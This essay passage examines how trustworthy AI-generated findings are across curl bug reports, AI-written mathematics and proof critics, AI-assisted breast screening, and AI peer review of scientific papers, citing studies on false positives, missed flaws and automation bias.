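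According to Stenberg (2026), *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the three false positives from May were limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. Other AI reports involve combinations of options that no real user is likely to try. A script can show that such a combination misbehaves, but somebody who knows how people use the software has to decide whether that is a security problem.

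Reports that misjudge a bug's severity mostly overstate it. In October curl began handling minor vulnerabilities in public, and some people worried that a researcher might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and reveal it to attackers. Stenberg thought the risk was low because it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Researchers gain credit, and sometimes money, from serious findings, so they have little reason to play them down. Maintainers can therefore trust these warnings much more on whether a bug exists than on how serious it is.

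True warnings have become a burden too. By November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published in the project's history up to the end of April. They refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. Even when each claim is easy to check, people can run out of time to check them all and fix the real flaws.

### Bugs that nobody has reported

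All these figures cover only bugs that somebody found. To tell whether a program has any left, Stenberg suggests looking at how old its vulnerabilities are when they are discovered. If tools caught nearly every flaw, they would soon run out of old ones and find only recent ones. In April 2026, the average age of curl's newly discovered vulnerabilities had not started to fall, and neither had the number of bugs the team was fixing. He concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but cautioned that this was weak evidence from a single project.

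The test can show that earlier searches missed many flaws, but it can't show how many remain, because a flaw's age is unknown until someone finds it. If no tool can recognise a certain kind of flaw, the average age of the flaws found might fall to almost nothing while many of that kind remain. Stenberg observed that AI tools had so far found new examples of familiar errors, not new kinds of error. This might mean that few other kinds exist, or that AI misses them too.

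The May scan also shows that a clean result can be unreliable. The AI reported that it had covered the code for HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic, and had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. The serious flaw reported in September was a memory-safety vulnerability in HTTP/2 uploads. The AI had missed it, unless the flaw entered the code after the scan. Anyone who took the May report as approval of that code would have been wrong, and checking the report's five warnings would not have revealed the mistake.

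Requiring a demonstration of each flaw can also hide real ones. A system like Mozilla's drops a suspected flaw when it can't produce a working test, which is sensible because most of those suspicions are probably false. But some may be real flaws that appear only after an unusual sequence of events. Nobody will know how many of the dropped suspicions are real unless someone investigates them by other means.

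### Errors in AI-written mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Once someone points to the line, another mathematician can usually confirm such an error with a short calculation. Deciding whether the rest of the proof can be saved may take much longer.

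OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers (0.4%) within a day, but more may contain errors. According to the Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. Readers of those papers only need to make sure that the computer checked the right statement. If each of the remaining 400 or so papers took 20 hours to referee, the work would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. Until people have done that work, a paper may have no reported errors only because nobody has read it closely.

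An AI critic can do some of this reading. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI writes a proof and another looks for gaps and errors. Both use GPT-5.5-Pro. The writer AI revises the proof after each round of criticism, and can also consult other models or have a program test a specific claim. The critic remembers earlier drafts for up to three rounds, then starts afresh. When it accepts a proof, a new copy of the critic that has seen none of the earlier discussion must accept it too.

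The system attempted FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems whose solutions had never been published. Expert referees judged six of its proofs correct, needing at most minor revisions, found partial progress in a seventh and rejected two. A technical failure prevented it from submitting an answer to the tenth. GPT-5.5-Pro alone solved four of the same nine problems at about a thirtieth of the cost. The improvement from four to six is small and can't all be attributed to the critic, because the full system also had outside advice, computing tools and many more attempts.

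Schmitt and colleagues report that the critic helped stop wrong solutions on almost all the problems. On the problem with only partial progress, it was essential to have a second check by a new copy of the critic that hadn't seen the earlier drafts. The critic that remembered those drafts accepted incomplete versions of the proof seven times, and a new copy rejected every one. Since the two copies were the same model, the difference must have come mainly from what they had read. The first critic appears to have believed the proof was finished because it had seen a series of faults repaired, as a human reviewer might.

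The critic made two notable mistakes in its final verdicts. At every stage, it rejected one proof that the referees later judged correct up to minor revisions. It also accepted a wrong proof that relied on a technical claim that the cited papers didn't establish. Gaps like this are hard to confirm, as are other omissions.

The researchers then gave the wrong proof to GPT-5.5-Pro again. Without help, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recognised that the gap was substantial after it saw a human solution, and agreed that the central claim was unproved after it read the referees' reports. AI models also misjudge how much flaws matter when they report bugs, but in this case the model was too lenient.

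Schmitt and colleagues also tried the system on 30 open problems from working mathematicians and received 21 responses. No mathematician reported that a claimed solution to the stated problem was false, but two solutions correctly answered easier questions than the mathematicians had meant to ask. The critic was unlikely to catch this because it interpreted the problem the same way as the author. The mathematicians noticed because they knew what they had meant. When nobody outside the system knows the intended question, such a mistake can go unreported even if every step of the proof is correct. Some proofs were also so dense that non-specialists would have had trouble following them, which makes others less likely to find an error.

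### Breast screening

When AI marks a possible tumour on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at the marked area immediately, but the patient may still need more images or a biopsy (a tissue sample). A false alarm can therefore lead to unnecessary tests as well as take up the radiologist's time, and a missed cancer can be fatal.

In January 2026 The Lancet published the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images of those that scored 8 or higher. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

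The software gave both warnings and reassurance. It marked where radiologists should look, and when it gave a score below 10, one person read the images instead of two. In interim results, this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

In the full results, Gommers and colleagues found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. To calculate these percentages, they counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it before the woman's next screening, often because she had noticed symptoms. Few other fields have such a convenient way to find out what a reviewer missed.

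Even so, the count of missed cancers is incomplete. For every 100 cancers in the comparison group, screening found about 74, and the other 26 came to light between screenings. With AI, about 23 came to light between screenings, a 12% drop that could be due to chance. Those 23 made up 19.5% of all the cancers in the AI group, so screening with AI must have found about 95. It therefore found about 21 more cancers, but only about 3 fewer came to light between screenings. Many of the other 18 or so were probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening, and some might never have caused any harm. In the comparison group, such tumours would have gone undetected without counting as missed.

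The trial compared two complete ways of screening, so it doesn't show how radiologists reacted to areas that the AI left unmarked. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, can lead people to follow a wrong warning or to overlook something because the machine gave no warning.

Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied this in 2004 with an older computer aid that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the computer's marks, and 19 others judged the same sets without them. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the computer had failed to mark correctly. Readers who saw the marks detected fewer cancers overall. The difference was greatest for the cancers that the computer had failed to mark correctly, which suggests that these readers took the absence of a mark as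 a sign that nothing was wrong.

That experiment contained far more computer errors than ordinary screening would, so it doesn't show that the aid made screening worse in practice. The Swedish trial suggests that good software can find enough extra cancers to outweigh any such harm. But AI can raise the total number of cancers radiologists detect and still make them less likely to notice the ones it misses.

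Wrong advice can affect experienced radiologists too. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%. A second radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's advice could catch some of these errors, but much of the reduction in workload in the Swedish trial came from using one radiologist instead of two.

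### Reviews of scientific papers

Scientists can check some criticisms of a paper by redoing a calculation or running its code. For others, such as a complaint that the experiments are too narrow, they have to judge what is reasonable in their field.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI reviewing so far, held in autumn 2025 at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score and didn't recommend whether to accept or reject the paper.

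Authors and programme committee members then rated human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the raters hadn't considered, but 0.38 worse for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 worse for containing technical errors of their own. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged the novelty and importance of the research poorly.

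These ratings are the impressions of people who chose to answer a survey. Someone who receives a convincing but false criticism may credit the reviewer with finding an error, so we can't tell from the ratings how many of the AI's criticisms were true. The reviews also seem to have had limited influence. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't.

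Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, examined the criticisms one by one. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI systems, which could read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated, and then whether it was important and well supported:

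| Reviewer | Correct | Incorrect or unclear | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 7.7% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 18.1% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 20.9% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than each paper's best human reviewer, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards. The limit of five criticisms per AI review may have helped GPT-5.2, because human reviewers could list as many small points as they liked. The scientists who rated the criticisms also chose the best and worst human reviewer for each paper, which probably widened the gap between those two rows.

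About 80–90% of the AIs' criticisms were therefore true, which is a respectable record. But the scientists didn't rate praise, so we can't tell from this study whether the AIs' warnings are more reliable than their praise.

It also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a criticism is correct. Two scientists independently rated each of 908 of the criticisms, and they disagreed about correctness in about one case in seven, which is roughly as often as the scientists judged GPT-5.2 to be wrong. They agreed on how important a criticism was only 60% of the time. Running a script can settle whether a program crashes, but no further test could settle many of these disagreements.

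Some false criticisms were easy to refute because the AI reviewer said something was missing and a single passage showed it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air quality in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, and one of the scientists pointed to the lines that describe the correction. The scientists left 37 comments about mistakes of this kind.

An even more common problem, found in 54 comments, was that the AIs didn't know a field's norms. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper gave too little information for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but the expert who rated the criticism called it irrelevant, because physicists at CERN normally keep such details within their collaboration. Someone who thinks physicists should publish more might disagree. The AIs also did useful work that human reviewers often skip, such as comparing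 the paper with its code.

### Flaws that every reviewer misses

Nobody knows how many flaws a paper contains, but the overlap between reviewers gives a rough idea of how many they miss. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the criticisms the first had raised. If all criticisms are equally easy to think of and reviewers work independently, each reviewer would find about 26% of the valid criticisms, and three would together find about 59%, leaving 41% unmentioned.

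Neither assumption is quite right. If some flaws are obvious and others are obscure, reviewers will agree on the obvious ones, and the estimate of missed flaws will be too low. If editors choose reviewers with different expertise, their criticisms will overlap little even when they miss few flaws, and the estimate will be too high. Many criticisms are also suggestions rather than flaws. The estimate still suggests that a paper's soundness is only weakly supported when two or three reviewers don't object to it.

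AI reviewers can catch problems that human reviewers miss. About 26% of their criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it would if they were independent, probably because they overlook many of the same things. One AI raised about 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made. Three independent AIs with the same success rate would together raise about 61%, but the three in the study raised only 46%. The AIs also made the same criticisms as each other about six times as often as human reviewers did.

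To count missed flaws directly, researchers have to plant them. Biswas and colleagues altered published papers to create 783 known flaws, and the AAAI-26 system caught about 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model that received a single instruction. The system caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of the flaws in how a paper presented its significance. The part of the system that specialised in significance had caught 53% of those flaws, so some never reached the final review even though the AI had found them. A researcher whose real paper was reviewed this way would have had no way of knowing that flaws had been left out. In the survey, 49.4% of the committee members thought that the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, but they could report only the omissions they noticed.

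*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for papers without planted flaws. It collects every flaw that any human or AI reviewer has raised, has another AI check each one against the paper, and measures how many of the confirmed flaws each reviewer found. This gives an AI credit for valid points that no human made. But adding a reviewer who finds something new lowers everyone else's score, even though their reviews haven't changed, and a flaw that all the reviewers missed doesn't lower anyone's score.
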